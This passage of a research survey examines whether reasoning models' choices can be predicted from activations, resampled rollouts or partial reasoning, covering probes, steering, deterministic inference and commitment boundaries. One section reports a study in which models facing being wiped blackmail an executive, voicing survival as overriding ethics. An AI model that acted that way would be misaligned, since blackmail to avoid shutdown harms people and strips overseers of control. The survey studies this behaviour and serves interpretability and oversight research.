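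Other studies find that activations add more to what can be predicted from the text alone. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) reports that a probe beat a word-based classifier by 7.4 percentage points at predicting whether a model would refuse a question or make up an answer. For predicting whether the answer would be correct, the gain was at most 3 points. *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) uses a cleverer control for a probe that predicts when a prompt will derail a 70-billion-parameter model's response. The researchers trained an identical probe on a 1-billion-parameter model whose responses never derailed in this way. The control probe reached a balanced accuracy of 72%, compared with 87% for the probe on the large model. Any competent model represents how ambiguous a prompt is, so much of the signal would be present in any such model's activations.

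Simple features can predict correctness better than probes when the test moves to new kinds of problems. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026), four measures of difficulty, including the number of premises and the length of the prompt, outperformed every probe on the model's state before the answer.

If a text classifier predicted the choice as well as the probe, someone who only wants a forecast would not need even the single pass. But this would weaken the claim that the model has already decided, since the activations might contain only a description of the prompt.

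### When the early and final readings disagree

An agreement rate a little over 80% is compatible with an AUROC above 0.95. If the scores for tool calls and for other responses each followed a bell curve of the same width, an AUROC of 0.95 would give about 88% correct predictions at the best threshold.

That leaves as many as one case in five in which the early reading pointed the wrong way. Since the final reading almost always matched the action, the model in those cases did what the later probe predicted. Perhaps it leaned one way and the reasoning changed the outcome, or perhaps the early probe misread the leaning. The agreement rate can't separate these. (Runs with reasoning switched off can help, and come up later.)

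A small experiment suggests that some of these cases are real reversals. Jo (2026), in *Committed Before Reasoning*, asked Qwen3-8B whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 meters away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but the model recommended walking in 194 of the 204 rollouts where it gave a recommendation. Nine of the ten "drive" rollouts had reasoning switched on. Jo then used an activation oracle, a language model fine-tuned to answer questions about another model's activations, to read the state just before the recommendation. The oracle answered "walk" for five of the six "drive" rollouts that Jo could test. It answered "walk" only 17% of the time on unrelated prompts, so "walk" wasn't its default answer.

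Six rollouts is a very small sample, and the oracle's answers depended on how the question was worded. When it had access to the start of the recommendation, it identified "walk" in 11 of 16 cases if the question named both options, but in only 2 of 16 if the question was open. Still, always predicting "walk" would have been right 95% of the time here, which illustrates how an early reading could be very accurate overall and miss nearly every case in which the model changes course.

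A signal that seems to be about a model's choice may be about something else. In *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools*, Sun, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained probes to predict whether a task *needs* a tool, which they determined by checking whether the model failed without one. The probes reached an AUROC of 0.89 to 0.96 across six models. But the models called tools far more often than they needed to. Qwen3-1.7B, for example, made 864 calls on 750 easy tasks, most of which models can generally solve unaided. Forecasts of tool calls based on need would therefore often have been wrong. Esakkiraja and colleagues avoid this problem by training their probes on the models' actions, although these probes could still be relying on information about whether a suitable tool exists.

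*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) draws a related distinction between decoding an answer from a model's activations and the model being committed to that answer. A probe may find the eventual answer at a point where the model would prefer a different one if it had to answer immediately.

### What steering a direction can show

The steering results are the main reason to think that the early signal helps cause the choice. If pushing activations along a direction changes what the model does, and pushing equally hard in an unrelated direction doesn't, the change isn't just the result of damage to the model. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* makes a similar comparison, using random directions at right angles to the probe's. In the smaller models, random pushes flipped up to about half of the answers, as they would if the model could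 no longer reason and was guessing. Pushes along the probe's direction flipped more answers in every case, and the difference was largest in the bigger models, which random pushes affected less.

It doesn't follow that the unsteered model decides by its position along that direction, because the tool-calling study used large pushes. Adding v once would move an average "no tool" state to the average "tool" state, so if this position determined the choice, a single v should flip a typical example. But on three of the four combinations, the weakest setting added four times v and flipped only 3% to 16% of choices. The model may store its decision in several places, or work it out again from the prompt in later layers, so that a change at one layer doesn't remove it. In that case, the steered direction is only part of what determines the choice.

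The timing of the push is a bigger problem. Both studies computed the direction from activations before the reasoning but kept adding it while the model wrote. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* acknowledges that some of the flips may therefore come from biasing the final answer token directly, and proposes testing this by stopping the push before the answer. As evidence that the answer doesn't depend on the written reasoning, the paper cites steered rollouts in which the reasoning stayed correct but the answer didn't follow from it. In one case, a model noted that limes are the cheapest fruit and then rejected the statement that they are. Biasing the answer token directly would produce the same pattern, even in a model that normally relies on its reasoning.

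The tool-calling results also suggest that steering may work partly through the written reasoning. At the strongest setting on When2Call, steering induced a tool call in 62% of Qwen3-4B's cases with reasoning on and 29% with it off. If the steering direction represented a finished decision, we would expect it to work at least as well when the model acts without reasoning first. With reasoning on, steering has more tokens to act on, and each altered sentence becomes input to the next.

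It is also unclear what the direction represents. In the "Baby Shark" example, steering could have made the model more inclined to call tools, or it could have made the volume tool seem relevant to the request, which then led to the call. *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* favors the second kind of explanation for its own probes. The words its directions most promote tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for Anachronisms, rather than answer labels. A model that represents a sentence as impossible has the information it needs to answer, but it may not yet have chosen an answer.

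GPT-OSS-20B shows the clearest gap between predicting a model's answers and steering them. A probe predicted its answers on Anachronisms with an AUROC above 0.9, but steering along the probe's direction had a negligible effect. The steering method may not suit this model, which sends each token through only some of its components. Esakkiraja and colleagues left it out of their steering tests because they thought that design required a different technique.

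A predictor doesn't need this causal evidence, because a signal can predict the choice without causing it. But causation matters when conditions change, because a signal that only correlates with the choice in one set of prompts may not do so in another. When Mendi and Bent applied a probe trained on short reconstructed conversations to complete ones, its accuracy fell to near chance.

### Probes learn from completed rollouts

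Esakkiraja and colleagues had to run the models to the end on the benchmark prompts and record what they did before they could predict anything from one pass. The 500 training examples per task in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* are also completed responses. The probe skips the reasoning for a new prompt, but its weights were fitted to the outcomes of reasoning on hundreds or thousands of earlier ones. Jo's oracle is a partial exception because it needed no training on the car-wash question, but it was also much less reliable.

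Because of this dependence on rollouts, a probe can get a high AUROC without detecting a decision. Suppose a model starts with no leaning toward accepting or refusing a certain kind of request, but its reasoning reliably finds a safety problem and ends in refusal. A probe trained on completed rollouts can learn to recognize that kind of request and accurately predict refusal, although the model hasn't decided anything when the probe reads its state. This probe would score as well as one that detects a decision, and it is good enough for forecasting as long as the new prompts resemble those in training.

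One pass over the prompt isn't enough when the choice depends on computation that only the written steps can do, as with the model that one-boxes only if a deep circuit outputs 1. Training on rollouts can teach the probe which choice each kind of prompt usually leads to, but that barely helps it predict a random circuit's output.

Another limitation is that each label records a single draw from the choice distribution. The AUROC scores above 0.95 would be impossible if most choices in these benchmarks varied a lot from run to run, so the models' tool calls were probably mostly stable. On prompts where the choice does vary, a single label can't show whether the model calls a tool 55% of the time or 99%.

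## The case that a predictor must estimate a distribution over many runs

If a model calls a tool in 55% of its rollouts on some prompt, whether it will call the tool depends on the rollout. The third view starts from cases like this. One full run is only a sample from the choice distribution, and the choice to be predicted will be another sample. Macar and colleagues similarly argue that a single chain of thought is an inadequate basis for explaining a model, because the model could have written many others.

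### How often two rollouts agree

Suppose a model facing Newcomb's problem one-boxes in 80% of its rollouts. The predictor simulates the model once, perfectly except for the random draws, and forecasts whatever that run chose. The real run then uses fresh random draws. Both runs one-box with probability 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64, and both two-box with probability 0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04, so the forecast is right 68% of the time.

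Running the model five times and forecasting the majority choice is more accurate. At least three of the five runs one-box with probability 0.942, so the forecast is right with probability 0.942 × 0.8 + 0.058 × 0.2, or about 76.5%. Always forecasting one-boxing is right 80% of the time, the highest accuracy any predictor can expect without access to the random draws.

| Probability of the likelier choice | One independent rollout | Majority of five rollouts | Always the likelier choice |
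|---|---|---|---|
| 55% | 50.5% | 50.9% | 55% |
| 80% | 68.0% | 76.5% | 80% |
| 99% | 98.0% | 99.0% | 99% |

If the more likely of two choices has probability p, one rollout matches another with probability p² + (1 − p)². This is lower than p by (1 − p)(2p − 1), a gap that peaks at 12.5 percentage points when p is 75%.

A cheap reading of the likelier choice can therefore beat a full simulation. A forecast that names the likelier choice with probability q is right with probability (1 − p) + (2p − 1)q. A single rollout names the likelier choice with probability p, so a probe does better than a rollout as soon as its q is above p. On prompts where the model one-boxes 80% of the time, the probe must identify one-boxing as the likelier choice on more than 80% of them. At 55% it needs to be only slightly better than a coin toss, and at 99% it can hardly ever be wrong. (The effect on payoffs in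 Newcomb's problem comes later.)

### Resampling from a point in the reasoning

To find out how a stretch of reasoning changes the distribution, researchers can keep the text up to some point and have the model continue from there many times. Macar and colleagues used this method, called resampling, on a scenario in which a model handles a company's email. The model reads that the chief technology officer will wipe it at 5 p.m. and that he is having an affair. They collected 20 rollouts that ended in blackmail from each of four reasoning models. For each sentence, they ran 100 continuations from the text before it and compared the endings with those that followed the original sentence.

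Models often bring a deleted idea back a few sentences later, which hides its effect. Macar and colleagues therefore kept resampling until the idea no longer came back. Sentences like "My survival takes precedence over other ethical considerations" disappeared after about one to four attempts, and removing them barely changed how the rollouts ended. Removing sentences that set out a plan had larger effects. Someone who read a single blackmail rollout could easily take the talk of survival as the warning sign and overlook the planning sentences.

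In the résumé study, Macar and colleagues sampled 500 rollouts for each résumé and candidate name, then continued each rollout once from every sentence. Remarks that the candidate was overqualified pushed the model toward "no". "Therefore, the answer is no" came before a "no" 99% of the time but had almost no effect, because the earlier text had already determined the answer. The model almost never cited ethnicity or gender in its reasoning, yet the name changed how often the influential sentences appeared. On average, differences in which sentences appeared accounted for 77.5% of the gap in decisions between Black women and White men, although the statistical test was significant for only five of the eight résumés. If this is right, the name acts mostly by changing how likely certain sentences are, and a single run reveals little about those probabilities.

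Many experiments on written reasoning insert text that the model didn't write. Macar and colleagues compared such edits with resampling in the blackmail scenario and a similar one about whistleblowing. They inserted sentences expressing, for example, doubt or an ethical concern. The sentences were handwritten, taken from another model, or taken from the same model in a different context. These insertions had small, unstable effects on the final choice. When the researchers instead resampled until the model itself wrote a sentence with the intended meaning, the effects were much larger, and in some cases blackmail or whistleblowing stopped altogether.

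The handwritten sentences did affect what the model wrote next. In the blackmail scenario, its plan shifted in the surrounding text 64.7% of the time with handwritten sentences and 67.4% with resampled ones. The model presumably returned to its earlier plan afterward. The planted errors in *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought* had a larger effect, but there the researchers replaced all of the reasoning, and a model can recover more easily from one odd sentence.

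Simulating the model with reasoning from another source, such as a cheaper model, saves effort but can give a poor prediction. If the model would hardly ever write that reasoning, it contributes almost nothing to the model's distribution of choices, so the choice that follows it is poor evidence of what the model usually does.

### Answer distributions along a rollout

Gonzàlez i Català, Bibiane-Schönlieb and colleagues (2026), in *Answer-Distribution Trajectories*, resample at regular intervals. They take one rollout, stop it every 16 tokens, and let the model finish 16 times from each stop. The estimated probability of answer a after k tokens is

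p̂ₖ(a) = (continuations from token k that end in a) / 16

This differs from forcing an answer because the model keeps reasoning to the end. The answer-distribution trajectory is the series of estimates from the bare prompt to the last reasoning token. In one example, 12 is the most probable answer at first, but its probability then shifts to 18.

The researchers did this with 16 open models on three sets of mathematics problems and one set of science questions. In some rollouts the correct answer was the most likely one throughout, while in others it became the most likely only late, or lost that position and regained it. They call a rollout a "stochastic miss" if the correct answer is the most likely at the end of the reasoning but the model gives another one, and a "fragile success" if the model answers correctly although a different answer was more likely. A predictor that read all the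 reasoning and named the most likely answer would be wrong in both cases.

Some of these cases may be estimation errors. With 16 continuations, an answer whose true probability is 60% appears less often than a single rival about 14% of the time. The error shrinks only with the square root of the number of samples, so halving it takes four times as many. *Forking Fast* (2026) proposes a statistical model that needs fewer samples. In this model, the distribution stays nearly constant over long stretches and changes suddenly at "forking points", sometimes after a single token.

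Gonzàlez i Català and colleagues also found that raising the temperature from 0.2 to 1.0 spread the probability over more answers and delayed the point after which one answer always held at least 80% of it. Training models to follow instructions had the opposite effect. A predictor that runs the model at a temperature other than the one used in deployment therefore estimates a different distribution. However, only one of the 16 models was a reasoning model, and the researchers capped the output at 600 tokens, so it is unclear how far these patterns apply to models that write thousands.

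### Predicting the rate and predicting the run

*It's the Problem, Not the Path* (Bulut, 2026) provides the most direct evidence for the third view. It uses public data in which a small DeepSeek reasoning model attempted 128 mathematics problems 256 times each. The outcome was whether the answer was correct, rather than a choice between actions. A probe on the model's state four tokens into its response had an AUROC of 0.849 when it ranked attempts across problems. Its AUROC fell to 0.496, no better than guessing, when it ranked attempts at the same problem, on the 22 problems where the outcome varied enough. The probe had mostly learned which problems the model tends to fail, and it could not predict which attempts at a given problem would fail.

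A follow-up test found some early information about individual attempts, but most of it came from three problems that the model rarely failed. In two of those, the failed attempts were four to six times shorter than the successful ones because the model had answered without reasoning when it failed.

A probe that reads the state before the first reasoning token can't distinguish a rollout that will call a tool from one that won't if both start from the same prompt. No tokens have been sampled yet, so the state is identical in both, apart from rounding. At best the probe can estimate the distribution over choices, so the high scores for early probes in the tool-calling study fit the third view as well as the second.

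Because a reasoning model samples its answers, a predictor has to estimate a distribution, but Bulut's results also suggest that it may not need many runs of each prompt to do so. On 192,315 answers from DeepSeek-R1, a predictor given only the outcomes of the other attempts at the same problem reached an AUROC of 0.873, and for 92% of the problems it had just one other attempt to use. A probe can also learn rates from one rollout on each of many prompts, as long as similar prompts lead to similar behavior.

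### Reproducing one particular rollout

A predictor that can reproduce the exact rollout can do better than any of these match rates. The software computes the seemingly random draws from a starting number called the seed. Anyone with the same weights, prompt, sampling settings and seed, and arithmetic that rounds the same way, will get the same tokens and the same choice. The predictor then has only one choice to find, but this method requires running the full reasoning, as in the first view.

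LMSYS's *Towards Deterministic Inference in SGLang and Reproducible RL Training* (2025) explains how SGLang, an open-source program for running models, makes token sampling repeatable. SGLang uses the seed to compute a noise value for each candidate token, adds the noise to the token's score, and picks the token with the highest total. The noise follows the Gumbel distribution, so each token is still picked with the right probability.

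Making the rounding repeatable is harder. Thinking Machines gave a large Qwen3 model the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different replies, the most common appearing 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens, but then 992 gave Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and eight as "New York City". The engineers then replaced the operations that add numbers in an order that depends on the batch size, and all 1,000 replies came out the same. In a speed test on a smaller model, 1,000 short replies took 26 seconds with the standard software, 55 with a first reproducible version and 42 with an improved one. LMSYS reports an average slowdown of about 34% for its own version, which at the time didn't support mixture-of-experts models, a design common among the largest models.

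Long reasoning gives rounding errors more chances to change a token. Yuan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?*, ran models at temperature zero on 12 combinations of GPU type, number of GPUs and batch size. With numbers in a common 16-bit format, a reasoning model's responses diverged on over 90% of the problems in one mathematics benchmark, compared with 2.2% in a 32-bit format. The runs split where two tokens were nearly tied. In one case, the probabilities were 49.75% for "know" and 43.91% for "have" in one run, but 46.64% for "know" and 46.65% for "have" in another.

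Runs with different text can still reach the same answer. On the same benchmark, the model's accuracy had a standard deviation of only about 1 percentage point across the 12 setups, although changes in individual answers may have canceled out. On a set of 30 harder problems, it was about 9 points.

Yuan and colleagues propose storing the weights in 16 bits and computing in 32. Cooper, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures*, found that this still produces slightly different numbers on different types of GPU. When they also fixed the order of additions, the layers that do most of the computation gave identical results on three generations of Nvidia hardware. They also found that one model's template inserts the current date into the prompt, which alone made runs on different days diverge on up to 37.6% of prompts.

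Checking a rollout afterward is easier than predicting it. In *DiFR* (2025), a verifier that has the seed computes which token it would have sampled at each step and measures how far the reported token is from that one. The verifier continues from the real tokens at every step, so one rounding difference doesn't make it diverge from the rollout. A predictor has only its own tokens to continue from, so a single early difference can lead it to a different choice.

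### When the choice hardly varies

A model often makes the same choice nearly every time it gets a given prompt, and in those cases it makes no practical difference whether a predictor estimates a single choice or a distribution. In Bulut's data, 22 problems accounted for 94% of the failures, so the model failed only about once in 200 attempts on the other 106. At that rate, using one rollout, taking the majority of five, and always predicting success differ in accuracy by about half a percentage point.

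With other prompts, the outcome can vary from run to run. Bulut took 148 cases in which one of two small models had succeeded in one to three of four attempts, and ran four more attempts on each. In 55 of them, three to five of the eight total attempts succeeded. In such cases, a predictor without the seed can't reliably forecast a single run, however much computation it uses.

The distinction also matters when the rarer choice is the important one. Suppose a model leaks a password in 1% of its rollouts. It would leak the password in about ten of 1,000 conversations, but a predictor that ran the model 100 times would have a 37% chance of seeing no leak.

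A predictor also can't tell from a few runs whether a new prompt is one of the stable ones. If a choice has a probability of 80%, five runs will all produce it about a third of the time. To show with 95% confidence that a choice's probability is above 99%, a predictor needs 299 runs that all produce it. Experience with similar prompts can replace most of those runs if the new prompt really is similar.

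## When the choice becomes readable as the model reasons

A predictor can also read a rollout before it ends, by probing the model's state or forcing an answer partway through the reasoning. If the first readings already match the final choice, that suggests the choice exists early, while readings that start out little better than guesses and improve as the text grows suggest that the reasoning builds it.

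Most of the evidence comes from questions with a correct answer, not from choices between actions.

### Recall questions and multi-step questions

Boppana and colleagues compared a probe, forced answers and a monitor (a second model that reads the reasoning so far) on rollouts from two large reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS-120B. The questions came from MMLU-Redux, a multiple-choice test that mostly requires recalling facts, and GPQA-Diamond, 198 graduate-level science questions that usually take several steps to solve.

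On MMLU-Redux, the probe and the forced answer predicted the final answer with high accuracy from the start, while the monitor caught up only later. On GPQA-Diamond, all three started much lower and improved gradually. To measure the contrast, the researchers smoothed each method's accuracy curve and averaged the difference in slope between the monitor and each of the other two methods. A score near 0 means both improve at the same pace, while a high score means the monitor is catching up with a method that was already accurate.

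| Comparison | MMLU-Redux | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1, probe and monitor | 0.417 | 0.012 |
| DeepSeek-R1, forced answer and monitor | 0.505 | 0.010 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, probe and monitor | 0.435 | 0.227 |
| GPT-OSS-120B, forced answer and monitor | 0.334 | 0.185 |

The contrast is strong for R1 and much weaker for GPT-OSS-120B. This may be partly because the researchers trained their probes only on MMLU-Redux. On GPQA-Diamond, R1's probe averaged 68% accuracy and GPT-OSS-120B's only 51%. The score also compares slopes rather than levels, so a probe that beat the monitor by a constant margin would still get 0.

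The monitor lagged partly because its instructions told it not to solve the question itself and not to guess too early. A strong model that answered an easy question itself would presumably match R1 most of the time. The MMLU-Redux result therefore shows that the activations contain an answer the text doesn't yet reveal, but it doesn't show that a predictor needs the activations to get that answer.

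Probes predicted the answers of larger models more accurately. Averaged over the full reasoning, probe accuracy on MMLU-Redux was 55% for a 1.5-billion-parameter model trained on R1's outputs, 73% for a 32-billion-parameter one, and 88% for R1. The smallest model's probe started near chance and improved sharply only in the second half of the reasoning. This fits the idea that early readings depend on recall, because a small model knows fewer of the answers.

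Even for R1 on MMLU-Redux, the probe was at least 90% confident from start to finish in only 215 of 522 rollouts. In one of these, the question was what people meant by the term "New World Order". R1 wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, but the probe's confidence did not change. On a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, the probe first favored the answer that would be right in Python 2, and its confidence rose to 90% as R1 considered each option. At step 38, R1 noticed the difference between the versions, and the text and the probe both switched to another answer. A predictor that stopped at 90% confidence would have been wrong about R1's final answer. Such errors were uncommon enough across many questions that Boppana and colleagues report saving up to 80% of the tokens on MMLU-Redux and 30% on GPQA-Diamond, at similar accuracy,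 by stopping once the probe was confident.

### Answers that need the written steps

A question can be easy for a model even if the model can't answer it in one pass. The grade-school word problems in GSM8K are an example. In *The Last Word Often Wins*, Garcia (2026) had two Qwen 2.5 models write out solutions to 200 of them, stopped the models after each step, and asked for the final answer immediately. These models follow instructions but aren't reasoning models. The table gives the share of correct answers.

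| Model stopped after | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| The question alone | 1.5% | 1.5% |
| Step 1 | 2% | 2% |
| Step 2 | 14% | 8% |
| Step 3 | 27% | 14% |
| Step 4 | 24% | 16% |
| The full solution | 56% | 49% |

After the first step, the smaller model could answer fewer than 4% of the problems it eventually solved. But Garcia compared the forced answers with the correct answer, not with the model's final answer, so a model that settled early on a wrong answer would look undecided. About half of the full solutions ended in a wrong answer.

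Han, Kim and Jeon (2026) avoid most of this problem in *When Answer Decodability Is Not a Decision* by using puzzles that the model nearly always solves. Each DecisionDepth puzzle has several candidates in the same role, so nothing on the surface marks the right one, and the model has to follow rules to find it. The researchers turned off Qwen3.5-4B's reasoning mode but asked it to write out its reasoning in the reply. It chose the right candidate in 98.7% of 1,040 rollouts. Immediately after the prompt, a probe identified that candidate 17.8% of the time, compared with 18.0% by chance.

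More powerful probes did no better. The largest, with 6.3 million parameters, could memorize nearly all of its training examples, but on new puzzles every probe scored between 15.7% and 19.3%. Testing Llama-3.1-8B without a probe gave similar evidence. It got 17.8% right when it had to answer immediately and 51.1% when it could write first.

A probe may miss an answer that the activations hold in some other form, so these results don't prove that the answer was absent. But they are evidence against assuming that answers to easy questions can be read early. Qwen3.5-4B almost never gets these puzzles wrong, yet a predictor using this probe would have to wait for the text. When an answer becomes readable seems to depend more on whether the model can recall it or has to compute it than on how often the model gets it right.

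### The commitment boundary

When reasoning does build the answer, a predictor may still not need all of it. Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary*, looked for the sentence at which the answer settles. They cut each reasoning text after every sentence, forced an answer, and recorded the model's confidence, pᵢ, meaning the probability of its most likely answer after i sentences. The commitment boundary is the sentence that raises confidence the most:

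i* = the value of i that maximizes pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Suppose a model's confidence is 0.10 before any reasoning, then 0.15, 0.12, 0.91 and 0.94 after four successive sentences. The boundary is at the third sentence because it raises confidence by 0.79.

Confidence usually rose abruptly, although this definition would pick out a sentence even if the rise were smooth. For GPT-OSS-20B, the largest rise was typically 4.6 times the second largest. The model's forced answers before the boundary were sometimes confident but different from its final answer, while those after it almost always matched.

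The researchers tested three open models on two sets of mathematics problems, a set of logic puzzles, and GPQA-Diamond. Gemma 4 often reached the boundary after 13% to 23% of its reasoning tokens, and GPT-OSS-20B after 43% to 68%, depending on the task. The two models differed by at least 20 percentage points on every task.

Scalena and colleagues conclude that model family matters more than task difficulty, which seems to conflict with the contrast between MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond. How they selected rollouts may explain part of the conflict. They dropped every rollout in which the model could answer correctly without reasoning, which removed the recall questions that made MMLU-Redux look so different. Their figures therefore describe where an answer settles on questions the model needs to reason about.

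Researchers changed some of the numbers in GPT-OSS-20B's reasoning on competition mathematics problems and forced the model to answer again, to test whether the text after the boundary still matters.

| Share of numbers changed | Answer unchanged, numbers before the boundary | Answer unchanged, numbers after the boundary |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

The reasoning before the boundary clearly matters more, but changing the text after it still altered 28% of answers at the higher setting. The later text can therefore affect the answer, although it rarely does when left as the model wrote it.

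Forced answers may also place the boundary too late. In Garcia's main experiment, models read a correct solution that ended with a false statement of the answer. Qwen 2.5-7B repeated the false answer 100% of the time, Qwen3-14B 48%, and Qwen 2.5-32B 1%. A model that has to answer at once may therefore copy an answer from the text. Some boundaries could mark only where the model first wrote its answer, several sentences after the answer had become predictable from its activations.

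Calculating the boundary requires comparing all the sentences, so a predictor can't do it until the rollout is over. Scalena and colleagues trained attention probes, which combine activations from several earlier points in the reasoning, to detect when the model has passed the boundary. On the mathematics problems used for training and testing, the probes responded at the boundary or shortly after it in 98% of rollouts for Qwen3-14B, 92% for GPT-OSS-20B and 62% for Gemma 4.

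Even a perfect detector can read only the rollout it is given. A predictor that must forecast before the real run begins has to start its own run, which will have different random draws. The two runs may still consider similar answers. When GPT-OSS-20B attempted the same problem more than once, the sets of wrong answers it held with confidence while reasoning had a median overlap of 0.71, where 1 means identical sets.

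### The candidate that the model is about to name

A probe that finds an answer partway through the reasoning may be detecting only the next few words. A model weighing several candidates writes their names, and just before it writes a name, its activations must contain the information needed to produce it. If that name happens to be the final answer, the probe will appear to have found a decision.

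Han and colleagues separated the two possibilities by training two probes on the same activations. One predicts which candidate the model will name next, and the other predicts the model's final answer. In the DecisionDepth tests below, they took readings just before the model first named a wrong candidate, and only where it hadn't yet named the right one. The Logical Deduction results come from a public set of ordering puzzles and include some readings taken after the right answer had appeared. Chance rates are in parentheses.

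| Model and task | Candidate named next | Final answer |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-4B, DecisionDepth | 96.6% (23.4%) | 22.1% (18.6%) |
| Llama-3.1-8B, DecisionDepth | 86.7% (24.4%) | 24.0% (19.2%) |
| Qwen3.5-4B, Logical Deduction | 70.5% (21.1%) | 16.6% (17.3%) |

The final answer became readable only when the model was about to write it. The probe was right 18.2% of the time sixteen tokens before Qwen3.5-4B named the answer in its conclusion, 39.3% four tokens before, and 85.7% one token before. Two tokens after the model named it, accuracy fell to 38.9%.

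To check that the final-answer probe could detect an answer, the researchers added an artificial signal for the right candidate to the activations. The probe was right 97.5% of the time with the signal at full strength and 31.7% of the time at a tenth of that strength. It could therefore find an answer stored in this form, though the model may store answers differently.

They also ran an exploratory test. Just before the model named one candidate, they replaced its activations at one layer with those from just before it named another. The model then named the other candidate in 70% of cases, but its final answer changed in only 0.5%, compared with 0.3% when they left the activations alone. This suggests that a model can be about to name a candidate without leaning toward it as an answer.

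Early readings on MMLU don't seem to have this flaw. Han and colleagues ran a similar comparison on Qwen3-8B with reasoning switched on, using only points where the next option letter differed from the final answer. The final-answer probe beat a constant guess by 62.8 percentage points, and the next-letter probe by 23.0. At points before the model had mentioned any option letter, the final-answer probe still beat a constant guess by 40.2 points. On the 102 questions the model got wrong, this probe predicted the model's own answer 79.8% of the time and the correct one 11.5%, so it wasn't just detecting the correct option.

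The confound could also affect the results of the tool-calling study by Esakkiraja and colleagues. It is unlikely to have affected the reading they took before the first reasoning token, because the model next writes the opening of its reasoning, not a tool call. It is more likely to have affected their near-perfect readings at the end, when the model is about to act. The DecisionDepth results also make it more plausible that the sharp drop early in the reasoning comes from reading a single token.

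### Probes that read one token or the whole text

The type of probe may account for some of the difference between DecisionDepth and MMLU. A standard linear probe reads the activations at one token, while an attention probe reads a weighted combination of all earlier tokens, with learned weights. On R1's MMLU-Redux rollouts, Boppana and colleagues found that a linear probe averaged 31.9% across the reasoning and an attention probe 88.0%. An attention probe trained on random labels got only 28.2%, so its extra flexibility alone doesn't explain the high score. The answer appears to be readable at certain tokens but not at most others, so a probe that reads a single arbitrary token can miss it.

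Han and colleagues used single-token probes on DecisionDepth and an attention probe over the whole text on MMLU. The model, the task, the reasoning mode and the points they measured also differed between the two, so the cause of the reversal is unclear. They tried to run both tasks with both models and the same attention probe, but the probes for the next candidate did not train reliably on DecisionDepth, so they had no valid comparison.

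Both groups ran similar tests on MMLU-Redux with the same 7-billion-parameter model, which was trained on R1's outputs. Boppana and colleagues used a probe over the whole text so far and got an average accuracy of 64% across the reasoning. Han and colleagues used an attention probe limited to 64 tokens and got 29.4% a quarter of the way through, compared with 26.7% for always guessing the most common letter. Their probe reached 91.5% only at the end. The comparison is rough because the 64% is an average and the 29.4% comes from a single point. A third of Han and colleagues' rollouts also ran out of tokens before giving an answer, and one of their control tests failed. Still, a predictor that used the shorter window would have concluded that the model hadn't settled on an answer.

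Forced answers have their own bias. For the 14- and 32-billion-parameter models trained on R1's outputs, forced answers became less accurate in the second half of the reasoning, while the probes became more accurate. Both methods were predicting the same final answers, so the interruption must have caused the drop. Boppana and colleagues suggest that a model cut off in the middle of a calculation may give whatever answer looks plausible from the latest step. Garcia's prefix test and the commitment boundary both rely on forced answers, so they may place some answers too late in the reasoning.

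The contrast between recall and computation holds despite these differences in method, because R1's answers on MMLU-Redux and GPQA-Diamond differ even when the same probe is used for both. But the differences in method make it hard to say exactly when a computed answer forms.

### Choosing whether to act

Of these five studies, only *Why2Speak* concerns a choice between actions, Qwen3-8B's decision whether to speak up in a group conversation. Mendi and Bent also read the model's activations 25%, 50% and 75% of the way through the reasoning. At all three points the probe's AUROC was between 0.64 and 0.68, no better than the classifier that saw only the prompt text, and it rose sharply only at the end. Meanwhile, a probe's accuracy at identifying the kind of gap in the conversation fell from 51% before the reasoning to 34% at the end, not far above the roughly 29% that probes trained on shuffled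 labels got. Mendi and Bent think the model first recognizes the situation and then spends the reasoning deciding what to do about it.

Both doubts about probes apply to the late rise. A probe reads one token at a time, so it can miss an answer held elsewhere in the text. The final reading also comes just before the model writes its decision, where a high score is expected. The probe read the decision almost perfectly in a copy of the model fine-tuned to decide immediately, but this doesn't settle the matter, because that copy was also about to write its decision. The test covered only 196 examples. On complete conversations, rather than the short reconstructed ones, there was also a modest early signal beyond what the text revealed.

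Interrupting the model provides some independent evidence that it decides late. When Mendi and Bent cut the reasoning in half and forced a choice, the choice differed from the original in 27.7% of cases. Some of these changes came from the interruption itself, since this model speaks up almost every time when it doesn't reason. Replacing the reasoning with neutral filler of the same length changed more of the choices (40.3%), so the first half of the reasoning does move the model toward its eventual choice.

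In the tool-calling study, by contrast, probes could predict the choice before any reasoning. The difference more likely comes from the choice itself than from the method, since both studies applied logistic regression to a single token just before the reasoning began and used similar models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B. It is often plain from the prompt whether a listed tool fits a request, while deciding whether a conversation needs a correction requires checking what people have said. This explanation remains a guess without a text-only comparison for the tool calls.

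These two studies are weak evidence about choices in general, and evidence from questions with correct answers doesn't transfer easily to questions without them. When a model is good at a subject, anyone who knows the facts can predict many of its answers. Whether a model refuses a borderline request or invites an applicant to interview depends more on how it weighs considerations, and a predictor has no answer key to consult. Scalena and colleagues left out models that use tools or carry out long tasks, and they note that such work may have no commitment boundary, or a different kind.

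## How often written reasoning changes the choice

Probes and forced answers show when a choice becomes readable, but a simpler test is to have the model choose once without written reasoning and once with it. If the two choices rarely differ, the immediate answer is a good predictor of the choice made after reasoning. The test also helps with the tool-calling results, where up to one in five early probe readings were wrong, because the immediate answer is a choice the model makes, not an estimate of its leaning that can be mistaken.

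### Moral verdicts with reasoning on and off

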